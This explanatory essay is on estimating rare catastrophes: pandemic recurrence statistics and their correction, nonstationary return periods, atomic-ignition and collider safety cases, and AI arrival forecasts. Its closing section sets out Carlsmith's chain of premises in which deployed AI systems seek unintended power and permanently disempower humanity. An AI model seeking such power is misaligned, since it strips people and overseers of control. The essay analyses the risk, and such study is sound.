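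Marani and colleagues measure an epidemic's severity by its intensity, the number of deaths divided by the world population at the start and by the duration in years. The 1918 influenza killed about 32 million people over three years, in a world of nearly 1.9 billion, so its intensity was 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. An epidemic that kills ten million people in one year is ten times as intense as one that kills ten million over a decade. Intensity is therefore a good measure of the strain on hospitals but a poor measure of total deaths.

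### Separating how often from how severe

The central step is to estimate the number of epidemics and their severity separately. Let q be the chance that any one epidemic is at least as intense as some threshold. In a year with n epidemics, the chance that at least one of them reaches the threshold is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

Marani and colleagues average this over 20-year windows, using the number of epidemics in each year. When q is small, the result is close to q times the average number of epidemics a year. They let the number of epidemics vary between windows but hold q constant, because a single curve fits the intensities of very different diseases over more than three centuries.

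This is the same calculation as multiplying the rate of nuclear crises by the chance that a crisis leads to war. Harmless false alarms provide little evidence about q in the nuclear case, but epidemics come in all sizes, so a modeler can estimate q by fitting a curve to the small and medium ones and extending it to the large ones.

For intensities above 0.001 per thousand per year, the fitted curve is

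q(i) = (151/395) × (1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001)/0.0113)^(−0.71).

The fraction 151/395 is the share of epidemics that were intense enough to be on the curve. At the intensity of the 1918 influenza, q is about 0.35 percent, or one epidemic in 285. The year with the most epidemics on record had 12, so the chance of at least one that intense in that year was about 4 percent.

The curve falls slowly because its exponent is −0.71. Among severe epidemics, raising the intensity threshold tenfold cuts the probability of exceeding it only by a factor of about five. Statisticians call this slowly falling curve a power-law tail. If intensities followed an exponential distribution instead, an epidemic 100 times as intense as the average would be about 10^39 times less likely than one 10 times as intense.

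An exponent between 0 and −1 also means that the fitted distribution has no finite average. The largest epidemic can dominate the total no matter how many are recorded. It is therefore risky to extend the curve far beyond the 1918 influenza, the most intense event in the record.

Marani and colleagues extended their fitted curve to far deadlier pandemics in a 2021 conference abstract, which predates the correction. They estimated that a pandemic that kills most of the world's population would recur every 12,000 years or less on average. A pandemic that killed half of humanity in a year would be almost 90 times as intense as the one in 1918. The Duke-NUS article went further, stating that a pandemic could be expected to eliminate all human life within the same 12,000 years. One extinction per 12,000 years would exceed even the looser bound, one in 14,000 a year, that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues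 drew from humanity's 200,000 years of survival. This comparison doesn't settle the matter, because today's population is denser and more connected than it was for most of that time, but the extinction claim needs much more support than a curve fitted to milder epidemics.

### A ninefold change in the rate

The yearly number of epidemics varied ninefold, from about 0.4 to 3.6, according to the conference abstract. A model with a constant rate puts the recurrence time of an epidemic like the 1918 influenza at 235 years for the whole period, but this estimate varies by date if the model lets the rate change.

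In March 2023, the journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). The researchers had found an error in their code and posted the revised code with their data in *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021). The table compares the original figures with the corrected ones.

| Epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 influenza | Original, 2021 | Corrected |
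|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability, range since 1600 | 0.27% to 1.9% | 0.11% to 0.89% |
| Recurrence time around 1918 | 91 years | 181 years |
| Recurrence time today | 400 years (332 to 489) | 877 years (730 to 1,081) |
| Recurrence time if diseases emerge three times as often | 127 years | 292 years |

The correction roughly halves the risk, but the main finding holds because the yearly probability still varies about eightfold. The correction also shows how fragile such estimates are, since the corrected figure for today, 877 years, is far outside the original 95 percent interval of 332 to 489 years.

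Even the corrected interval is probably too narrow. Marani and colleagues obtained it by randomly shifting each historical observation by up to 50 percent and repeating the calculation 10,000 times. This accounts for errors in old death tolls but not for chance variation in the number of recent epidemics. The present-day estimate uses only the count for 2000 to 2019, and the published probabilities imply that this count was about six. A true rate anywhere from two to thirteen epidemics per twenty years could plausibly produce a count of six. That uncertainty alone would widen the interval to roughly 400 to 2,400 years.

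The last row of the table is a scenario in which the number of epidemics triples over the coming decades, which roughly triples the yearly probability of an extreme one. Marani and colleagues consider this consistent with other research, which found that new diseases emerged increasingly often between 1940 and 2000, partly because of environmental change. In their own data, however, epidemics became less frequent, falling from an average of more than one a year before 1945 to about one every three years since 2000. Some of that difference may come from what historians recorded and how, although the researchers expect reporting problems to matter mostly in the early part of the record.

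### Two percent a year and 38 percent in a lifetime

*Statistics say large pandemics are more likely than we thought* (2021), a Duke University press release carried by Medical Xpress, put the probability of a pandemic with an impact similar to COVID-19 at about 2 percent in any year. According to the release, this meant that someone born in 2000 had about a 38 percent chance of experiencing one. But at 2 percent a year, the chance reaches 38 percent after only 24 years and 87 percent over a 100-year life.

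The lifetime figure is in the original paper, which calculates it as

1 − (1 − 1/209)^100 = 0.38.

The horizon is 100 years, and the yearly probability is 1/209, or 0.48 percent. The 2 percent figure is not in the paper and is probably a rounding of 1/59, or 1.7 percent, which the paper gives for a different event.

That event is COVID-19 as it actually unfolded. By mid-2021 it had killed about 3.5 million people in 72 weeks, an intensity of 0.33 deaths per thousand people per year. The 209-year figure is for the pandemic that might have happened without distancing, contact tracing and quarantine. Modeling suggested that deaths in some countries could have been up to eight times higher, so Marani and colleagues multiplied the intensity by eight, to 2.63.

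| | COVID-19 as observed | COVID-19 without control measures |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity, deaths per 1,000 people per year | 0.33 | 2.63 |
| Original recurrence time | 59 years | 209 years |
| Original chance, one year / 100 years | 1.7% / 82% | 0.48% / 38% |
| Corrected recurrence time | 129 years | 523 years |
| Corrected chance, one year / 100 years | 0.78% / 54% | 0.19% / 17% |

The press release thus combined the yearly chance of the milder event with the lifetime chance of the worse one. It also shortened the period from a lifetime to 21 years, giving 38 percent as the chance that someone born in 2000 would have experienced such a pandemic "by now", meaning 2021. Duke-NUS repeated the claim in its adaptation of the release. The mistake is easy to miss because a 2 percent yearly chance compounds to 35 percent over 21 years, which is close to 38 percent.

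The paper's use of an unchecked COVID-19 pandemic for its lifetime figure is defensible, because the severity curve comes from epidemics that ran their course without modern medicine. But the eightfold multiplier is a high estimate for some countries, and applying it to the whole world probably overstates the pandemic's intensity and therefore understates its likelihood. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, even though the paper's main finding is that the rate changes.

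The correction changed both popular figures. It lowered the lifetime chance from 38 to 17 percent, or from 76 to 44 percent if diseases emerged three times as often. The summary at the front of the corrected paper still gives 38 percent. The 2 percent figure was already spreading before the correction, and Joi (2022) repeated it for the vaccine alliance Gavi in *New study suggests risk of extreme pandemics like COVID-19 could increase threefold*.

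### Return periods when the rate changes

Hydrologists had the same problem with floods. A "100-year flood" is one with a 1 percent chance of happening in any given year, as the hydrologist Richard Vogel explained in EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy*. If the chance stays at 1 percent, the average wait between such floods is 100 years, but two can occur in consecutive years.

When the yearly chance changes, the average wait is no longer one divided by this year's probability. Salas and Obeysekera (2014), in *Revisiting the Concepts of Return Period and Risk*, showed how to calculate it. Write p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on for the probabilities in successive years. For the first flood to come in year 3, years 1 and 2 have to pass without one, which gives a probability of (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)p₃. Weighting each year by its probability gives the expected wait:

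T = 1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) + …

With a constant p, this sum reduces to 1/p.

TU Delft's teaching page *Return Period Under the Nonstationary Assumption* describes an alternative that fixes the probability and lets the size of the flood change, so the flood with a 1 percent chance gets larger each year. A dam builder may find it more useful to know the risk over the dam's whole planned life. *Design Life Level* (Rootzén and Katz, 2013) proposes a measure of this kind because ordinary return periods assume a stationary climate.

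Survival analysis covers all of these cases. Read and Vogel (2016), in *Hazard function theory for nonstationary natural hazards*, treat each year's flood probability as the hazard rate and add it up to get the survival curve. In their simplest model, floods grow by a factor M every d years, and a flood that starts with yearly probability p₀ has the hazard rate

λ(t) = p₀^(M^(−t/d)).

Suppose floods grow by 10 percent per decade. A 500-year flood, which has a 0.2 percent annual chance today, will have a 2.1 percent annual chance in fifty years, making it a 47-year flood. The chance of at least one such flood during those fifty years is 36 percent, compared with 10 percent without the trend. The flood has an even chance of occurring within 60 years, compared with almost 350 years without the trend. Read and Vogel found that their survival curves agreed with simulated waiting times.

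The old formula still works when the change is slow enough. Calvani and Perona (2025), in *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends*, calculate how slow the change must be and report an error of about 5 percent in the best cases they tested. In one example, they allow the return period to change by at most one year per calendar year. Epidemics would exceed that limit, since the corrected recurrence time of a 1918-like epidemic rose from 181 to 877 years in about nine decades, or by seven or eight years per calendar year.

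So "once in 877 years" describes the current yearly probability, and it equals the expected wait only if that probability stays constant. If the rate tripled steadily over the next fifty years and then stayed there, the expected wait would be about 310 years. The cumulative hazard for the next century would be 0.285, which gives a 25 percent chance of such an epidemic, compared with 11 percent at a constant rate.

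There have been enough epidemics to estimate a hazard that changes over time. The 395 epidemics before 1945 average about 23 per twenty-year window, with a typical error of five either way, so a ninefold change is far too large to be chance. No such window contains a nuclear war, so a falling rate and a constant one fit that record almost equally well. Past epidemics can only be used to estimate past rates. Future rates depend on a forecast of how often new diseases will emerge, and the difference between 11 and 25 percent comes entirely from that forecast.

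The number of extreme events also provides a rough check on the fitted curve. If each of the 395 epidemics had a 0.35 percent chance of matching the 1918 influenza, we would expect about 1.4 to do so, and one did. The agreement is reassuring, but the check is not independent because the 1918 influenza was one of the epidemics used to fit the curve.

### Engineered pathogens

The severity curve is based only on death rates from natural pathogens. The frequency of engineered pathogens would depend on how many people had the skill and the wish to make them, rather than on contact between humans and animals. Their severity could also differ, because a designer could select for traits that natural pathogens rarely combine. Past epidemics and future attacks are therefore not exchangeable, and adding more natural epidemics to the data would not change that.

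Some of the epidemic record would still be relevant to deliberate releases. An engineered pathogen would have to spread through the same cities as a natural one, and its victims would be treated in the same hospitals. An attacker might also release a natural pathogen. But the record can only help estimate what happens after a release, not how often releases happen.

The rates of natural and engineered epidemics add, so the natural rate of about 0.11 percent a year for an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza is a minimum for the total. The record puts only a weak limit on how much engineered pathogens add. None has caused an epidemic on that scale in the fifty or so years since genetic engineering began, but by the same arithmetic used for years without a nuclear war, this rules out only a constant rate above about 6 percent a year. That limit is more than fifty times the natural rate,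 and it assumes that the danger stayed the same while the tools became cheaper and better.

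## The first atomic test and particle colliders as dangers faced once

An engineered epidemic would resemble natural ones once it began to spread, but some experiments raise fears of a catastrophe with no past cases, because nobody has done the experiment before. Before the first atomic test in July 1945, and again before starting two large particle colliders around 2000 and 2008, physicists had to address fears that a single experiment might destroy the world.

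### Whether the air could burn

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released would heat the neighboring air and fuse its nitrogen too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount that J. Robert Oppenheimer traveled to see Arthur Compton, the leading expert on how very hot air cools, and that the two concluded they needed more experiments. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, thought ignition very unlikely, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

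Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the case against ignition in a classified 1946 report, LA-602, a year after the test. Their argument rests on an energy balance, since burning can spread only if the heated air gains more energy from fusion than it loses.

They estimated the energy gain by assuming that each fusion of two nitrogen nuclei releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most the reaction could provide. They based the chance of fusion on the size of the nuclei, with and without a correction for the electrical repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart. They estimated the energy loss by tracing how the energy escapes. The fragments of each reaction collide with other nuclei and heat them, and the nuclei pass some of that heat to the electrons. The hot electrons give off X-rays, which carry the energy away because air is transparent to X-rays of this kind.

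The energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. Konopinski and his co-authors called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor, but were not entirely comfortable with it. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes their remark that it falls quickly as the temperature rises, to only about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. But 10 MeV corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees, while nuclear explosions heat the air to a few million.

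The inputs were also pessimistic. In the early 1950s, Alexander Zucker and others at Oak Ridge measured nitrogen fusion with an accelerator built for the purpose and found that nuclei fuse less readily than their size alone would suggest.

### Three in a million

A safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of energies, and converting it into a probability requires some estimate of how wrong the inputs might be. In 1959, however, the writer Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton reportedly told her that he would have stopped the bomb project if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

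Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's figure. LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability of ignition or any basis for one. It mentions only a distant possibility that burning might spread in some more complicated way, and recommends further work. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Compton apparently never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that he probably did give the figure. It is better evidence of how much risk Compton would accept than of how likely ignition was.

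The safe outcome can't settle the dispute, because the test had a 99.9997 percent chance of leaving the atmosphere intact if Compton's figure was right and a 100 percent chance if Bethe was right.

### Why the test had no annual risk

Any risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere came from the detonation itself, so an annual probability of ignition would have been meaningless. Delaying the test by a year, to July 1946, would not have increased the risk, and once the fireball had cooled, that test could no longer ignite the atmosphere. Similarly, a generator's chance of failing to start is measured per attempt.

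Repeated bomb tests differ from repeated generator starts. A generator can fail each time it is started, but whether burning can spread through air around a bomb of a given size is a fixed physical fact. If one 20-kiloton bomb can't ignite the air, a thousand identical bombs set off under the same conditions can't either. If the chance of ignition is three in a million for the first bomb, the total chance for a thousand bombs is therefore still close to three in a million, not three in a thousand. The estimate reflects physicists' uncertainty about that fact, and the first test removes most of that uncertainty.

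Wiescher and Langanke report that the fear of ignition persisted throughout the testing program, as physicists moved on to hydrogen bombs and to explosions underwater, where matter is much denser. In 1961, the Soviet Union set off a 50-megaton bomb, 2,500 times as powerful as the first test bomb, and the air did not ignite. Physicists thus faced the danger in a series of steps rather than once, with each step going a little beyond what earlier tests had covered.

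### Cosmic rays as earlier trials

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, was built to smash gold nuclei together. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, collides mostly protons, at much higher energies. Critics worried about three kinds of disaster:

- A collision might produce a microscopic black hole that swallows the Earth.
- It might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might convert every nucleus it met into more of itself.
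- It might tip empty space into a lower-energy state. This change, called vacuum decay, would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

Although no one had run these colliders before, similar collisions already occurred in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, strike the Earth, the Moon and one another, some with more energy than any collider can supply. If N such collisions have caused no disaster, the chance of disaster per collision is unlikely to be much more than 1/N. An experiment with n collisions then carries a risk of at most about n/N.

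The safety review Brookhaven commissioned from Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, applies this reasoning to vacuum decay. An earlier study had found that about 10^47 comparable cosmic-ray collisions had occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would make about 2 × 10^11 collisions over ten years. Dividing the second number by the first bounds the risk at 2 × 10^−36 over the machine's lifetime. Jaffe and colleagues state all their bounds per lifetime of RHIC, which makes sense because the total risk depends on how many collisions occur, not how quickly.

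Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimate that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programs on Earth. By the same calculation used for years without a nuclear war, 100,000 safe programs rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a risk above three in 100,000 per program. For a population of 6.5 billion, a risk of that size means about 200,000 expected deaths. Cosmic-ray collisions with stars provide much stronger evidence, because Ellis and colleagues estimate that nature has completed the equivalent of about 10^31 LHC programs across the visible universe and repeats some 3 × 10^13 more every second.

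### What the analogy has to assume

These counts work as a base rate only if natural and artificial collisions are exchangeable, and the two kinds of collision differ in at least one important way. A cosmic ray hits a target that is nearly at rest, so the debris flies onward at high speed. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave debris nearly at rest. A dangerous particle made by a cosmic ray might therefore pass through the Earth harmlessly, while the same particle made in a collider might stay in it.

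Physicists responded by looking for places in nature where the particle would have been trapped. The evidence from each place closes one gap in the argument but depends on its own assumption.

| Natural record | What it shows | How it could miss a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon | About 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei have not destroyed it | Fast strangelets might break up before they stop, and gold might behave differently from iron |
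| Gas between the stars | Slow strangelets would end up in new stars and make them explode, but supernovae are rare | Strangelets might decay before they reach a star |
| White dwarfs and neutron stars | They are dense enough to stop even fast, neutral black holes, and they still exist | The models of how black holes form and grow might be wrong |

The entry on interstellar gas comes from a separate study by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, listed possible flaws in both strangelet arguments. Jaffe and colleagues accept that a strangelet could last long enough to be dangerous at RHIC, about a ten-millionth of a second, but still decay long before reaching a star if it was made in space. They also note that they had to extrapolate because there are no direct measurements of cosmic-ray nuclei much heavier than iron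 at RHIC's energies.

They reply that these loopholes weaken the evidence from nature but do not make a disaster more likely. A strangelet catastrophe would still require strange matter to be stable in bulk, last long enough in tiny lumps, carry negative charge, and form in a violent collision. They consider each of these conditions unlikely on theoretical grounds. Kent agrees that the possible flaws he found do not affect the theoretical arguments.

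By 2008, physicists also had data from RHIC. The particles it produced fitted a simple thermal model, and Ellis and colleagues concluded from this that the LHC would produce strangelets, if they exist, at a lower rate than RHIC. Collider data can therefore provide some of the base rates for later colliders if builders raise the energy in stages, although they have to assess the first machine at each new energy using evidence from the previous one.

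### Kent's case against the bounds

Kent's 2003 paper is about how small a bound on catastrophe risk has to be to be acceptable. Dar and his co-authors had put the chance of a strangelet catastrophe over RHIC's ten years below one in 50 million and called this a safe and stringent limit. For a world population of six billion, that limit allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent argues that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The bounds from the Moon allowed between about 0.1 and 60,000 expected deaths, depending on the assumptions. By the same calculation, Compton's figure of three in a million corresponds to about 7,000 expected deaths, given a 1945 world population of about 2.3 billion.

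Dar and his co-authors also inferred that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years, but the bound allows a disaster to become likely in that time. If the risk is at the bound, each ten-year run adds 2 × 10^−8 to the cumulative hazard. Over 50 million runs the total is 1, which means a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth.

Kent says that these bounds are not estimates, and he thinks the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. He objects that physicists and administrators treated the bounds as sufficient without the theory. Jaffe and colleagues withdrew their reassuring descriptions of the bounds after Kent criticized them, but as far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh authorization based on the revised review.

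Kent then compares the bounds with British policy on radioactive waste, which does not accept an annual risk above one in a million of killing about five people. Scaling this to the whole population gives a limit of about 10^−15 a year for human extinction, before counting future generations. Benefits could justify a somewhat looser limit, as he partly concedes, but it's hard to see how any single argument could establish a probability that low.

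### Correcting for who is left to look

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, considered how the anthropic shadow affects the evidence for collider safety. For most disasters, the survival of other planets and old stars provides evidence free of this bias, because astronomers could have seen them implode and survived. Vacuum decay is the exception because it travels at the speed of light, so no one could observe it before it reached them.

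Their solution was to use the Earth's date of formation. Suppose vacuum decay destroys regions of space at a constant rate, so that a region survives to time t with probability e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between catastrophes. If f(t) describes when habitable planets form, the planets on which observers find themselves follow

f(t) × e^(−t/τ),

scaled to add up to one. A short τ shifts this distribution toward early planets. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were below 1.1 billion years, the chance of observers finding themselves on a planet that formed so late would be less than one in 1,000. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore put the natural rate of such catastrophes at no more than about one per billion years. Taking natural collisions to be at least 1,000 times as likely as colliders to trigger a disaster, they reached a limit of 10^−12 a year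 for colliders.

Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the formation date is usually irrelevant. At a constant hazard, a planet's chance of lasting its first 4.6 billion years is the same whenever it formed. An early date is more likely only if the catastrophe could also have ruined the region before the planet existed, and a passing strangelet or asteroid could not have done that. Vacuum decay could have, and the longer version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper relies on the formation date only for that case. Kent's more serious objection is that, under cautious assumptions, the review for RHIC supports a ratio of only 10, not 1,000, which would raise the limit to 10^−10 a year.

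### When the safety argument is wrong

Physicists have quoted far smaller numbers than these. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who reviewed the LHC's safety, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at an Oxford conference. Such a number depends on the argument behind it, and any human argument has a greater chance than 10^−40 of being wrong.

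Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this point into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report provides P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument holds. The probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the chance of catastrophe would be only one in 1,000. The total is

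(10^−9 × 0.999) + (10^−3 × 10^−3) ≈ 1.001 × 10^−6,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. Replacing one in a billion with Mangano's 10^−40 would lower the total by only about 0.1 percent.

The chance that the report's argument is flawed may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The argument by Dar and his co-authors has about 30 steps, and if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent. The safety case for RHIC did contain a flaw, the observer bias that Tegmark and Bostrom corrected after the collider had been running for five years.

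Readers can also apply the formula to their doubts about it. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and readers should take the report at face value, the probability of catastrophe is about 10^−7, a hundred times the reported figure.

The weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what value to give it for the LHC. They show that P(X | not A) must be below 0.15 percent for the risk to be acceptable, if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. They think a value that low would need a substantive argument.

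But even if the argument from cosmic rays (A) is flawed, its conclusion may still be true. For strangelets there is a separate reason to expect this, because a disaster would need all four of the conditions that Jaffe and colleagues listed. If each condition has a one in 100 chance, independently of the others, P(X | not A) is one in 100 million. With a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the second term then falls from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The assumption of independence matters more than the made-up figures of one in 100, because all four conditions depend on the same theory of quarks, and a mistake in that theory could make several of them more likely at once.

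For this reason, Ord and colleagues prefer several arguments that would fail in different ways. They praise the three-part case that any black holes made by the LHC would be safe. The black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they are both stable and neutral, the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars limits how fast they can grow.

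### Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues sort flaws into errors of calculation, model and theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was an error of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth.

Their example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They understood the physics, but their model of the explosion left out the break-up of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

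The test is a useful warning because its designers were experts at a leading laboratory who knew the stakes, and they were still wrong by a factor of between two and four. If Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had underestimated the energy from fusion by as much, their safety margin of 1.6 at 10 MeV would have disappeared, though not the far larger margin at temperatures that bombs reach. A safety margin protects against an overlooked reaction only if it is larger than that reaction's contribution, which nobody can estimate while the reaction remains overlooked.

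Castle Bravo alone can't be used to estimate P(not A). Ord and colleagues picked it because it went wrong, and estimating a rate would also require the number of tests that went as predicted.

### Theories and natural analogues

Even at their weakest, the safety cases for the bomb and the colliders had advantages that the case for a new technology may lack. For atmospheric ignition, theory bounded the outcome. A fire goes out if it loses energy faster than it gains it, so Konopinski and his co-authors did not need to predict how a fireball would develop. They could also exaggerate every uncertain input in the dangerous direction and check whether the conclusion held.

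For billions of years, cosmic rays had caused collisions at the energies planned for colliders. Physicists could say fairly exactly how these natural collisions differed from the planned ones, and could then look for a star or a moon where the difference would not affect the comparison.

No known quantity, such as energy, limits the damage from a technology whose effects depend on what people or machines choose to do with it. If the technology is also new in kind, it has no natural precedent to serve as evidence of its safety. Its developers may still have tests and informed opinions, but they can't derive a small P(X | A) as the physicists did. Their estimate must then depend mostly on P(X | not A), which even the physicists could not determine.

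## Transformative AI as an arrival date and a chance of failure

Physicists could choose the day they switched on a collider. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, or whether it will, so modelers usually split the risk into two factors: a probability distribution over arrival dates, and the conditional probability of catastrophe given arrival. If f(t) is the chance that transformative AI arrives in year t, and p(t) is the chance that an arrival in that year ends in catastrophe, the total risk is

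f(1)p(1) + f(2)p(2) + f(3)p(3) + …

When p is the same for every date, this is just the chance of arrival multiplied by p.

Hellman's nuclear estimate has a similar form, but crises recur, so historians can count them. Transformative AI has never arrived, so neither factor can be estimated by counting past cases.

### Counting the years without AGI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) deliberately uses very little evidence to estimate AGI's arrival date. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has since heard only how much effort researchers put in each year and that they have not yet built AGI.

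The simplest version treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. With a flat prior on that chance, 64 years without AGI by 2020 give a 1 in 66 chance for the next year. The same kind of calculation used for the years without nuclear war gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects a flat prior because it implies that researchers starting in 1956 had a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. It falls to 83 percent if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99 percent if it lasts a month.

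He solves this by choosing the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year, instead of letting the flat prior set it at one half. If that probability is 1/N, his preferred version gives a chance of 1/(N + n) for the next year after n failures. His central choice is 1 in 300, so the annual chance after 64 failures is 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2 percent. A small first-trial probability makes failure unsurprising, so 64 failures lower the annual chance only slightly.

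The start date determines how many failures there have been. Besides 1956, Davidson tries 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain became affordable, and 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols. He also tries 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always wanted to automate their work. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036.

| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 | Start in 5000 BC |
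|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

The last column is misleading because it gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress and uses a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the 5000 BC start gives 3.1 percent, not much below the 4.2 percent for the 1956 start.

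That leaves the first-trial probability as the most important choice, and Davidson uses four reference classes to constrain it:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Allowing for the failures missing from such a list, he gets a conservative estimate of 1 in 300 and an optimistic one of 1 in 50.
- Other transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020. Few of these will arrive in any one decade, which suggests a ceiling of about 1 in 100.
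- Technologies that transformed work and society. History has perhaps two examples, which suggests a ceiling of 1 in 130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year.

Davidson finds the first class the most informative. The last class has the best data, but he finds it the least informative. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

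A trial can also be a fixed percentage increase in research effort or computing power instead of a year. Both were growing quickly, so many more trials fit into the years to 2036, and the central estimate rises to 8 percent with research effort and 15 percent with computing power. Davidson mixes all three kinds of trial and gives a 10 percent initial weight to AGI being impossible, which results in an overall estimate of 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give between 1 and 18 percent by 2036.

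A commenter on *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI research never had a clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson agrees that independent trials are unrealistic but argues that his inputs affect the result more than this assumption does. He also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades the chances were within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

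More seriously, the method ignores all evidence about how close AGI is, as Davidson also acknowledges. Six more years without AGI lower his central estimate of the annual chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. In recent years, however, many forecasters have moved their dates closer because of what they saw AI systems could do. His figures are a reasonable starting point, but by 2026 the evidence he left out matters much more than the evidence he used.

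### Six premises for catastrophe

Davidson estimates only the arrival date. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates both factors for one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems gain power that nobody meant them to have. His argument has six premises, and he gives each one a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
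| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power works | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
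| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's six premises multiply to about 5 percent. Premise 1 is the probability of arrival by 2070, which he puts at 65 percent and invites readers to replace with their own forecast. The other five multiply to 7.9 percent, which is p, the chance of failure given arrival. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. If he still put arrival by 2070 at 65 percent, p had risen above 15 percent.

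Small errors in the same direction compound over a long chain of premises. Raising the probability of each of premises 2 to 5 by ten percentage points doubles p, from 8 to 16 percent. Carlsmith warns that people may judge later premises without fully imagining that the earlier ones are true, and may hesitate to call any premise nearly certain. Both habits lower the product. The product also excludes catastrophes that could happen even if some premise is false, for which he would add a percentage point or two.

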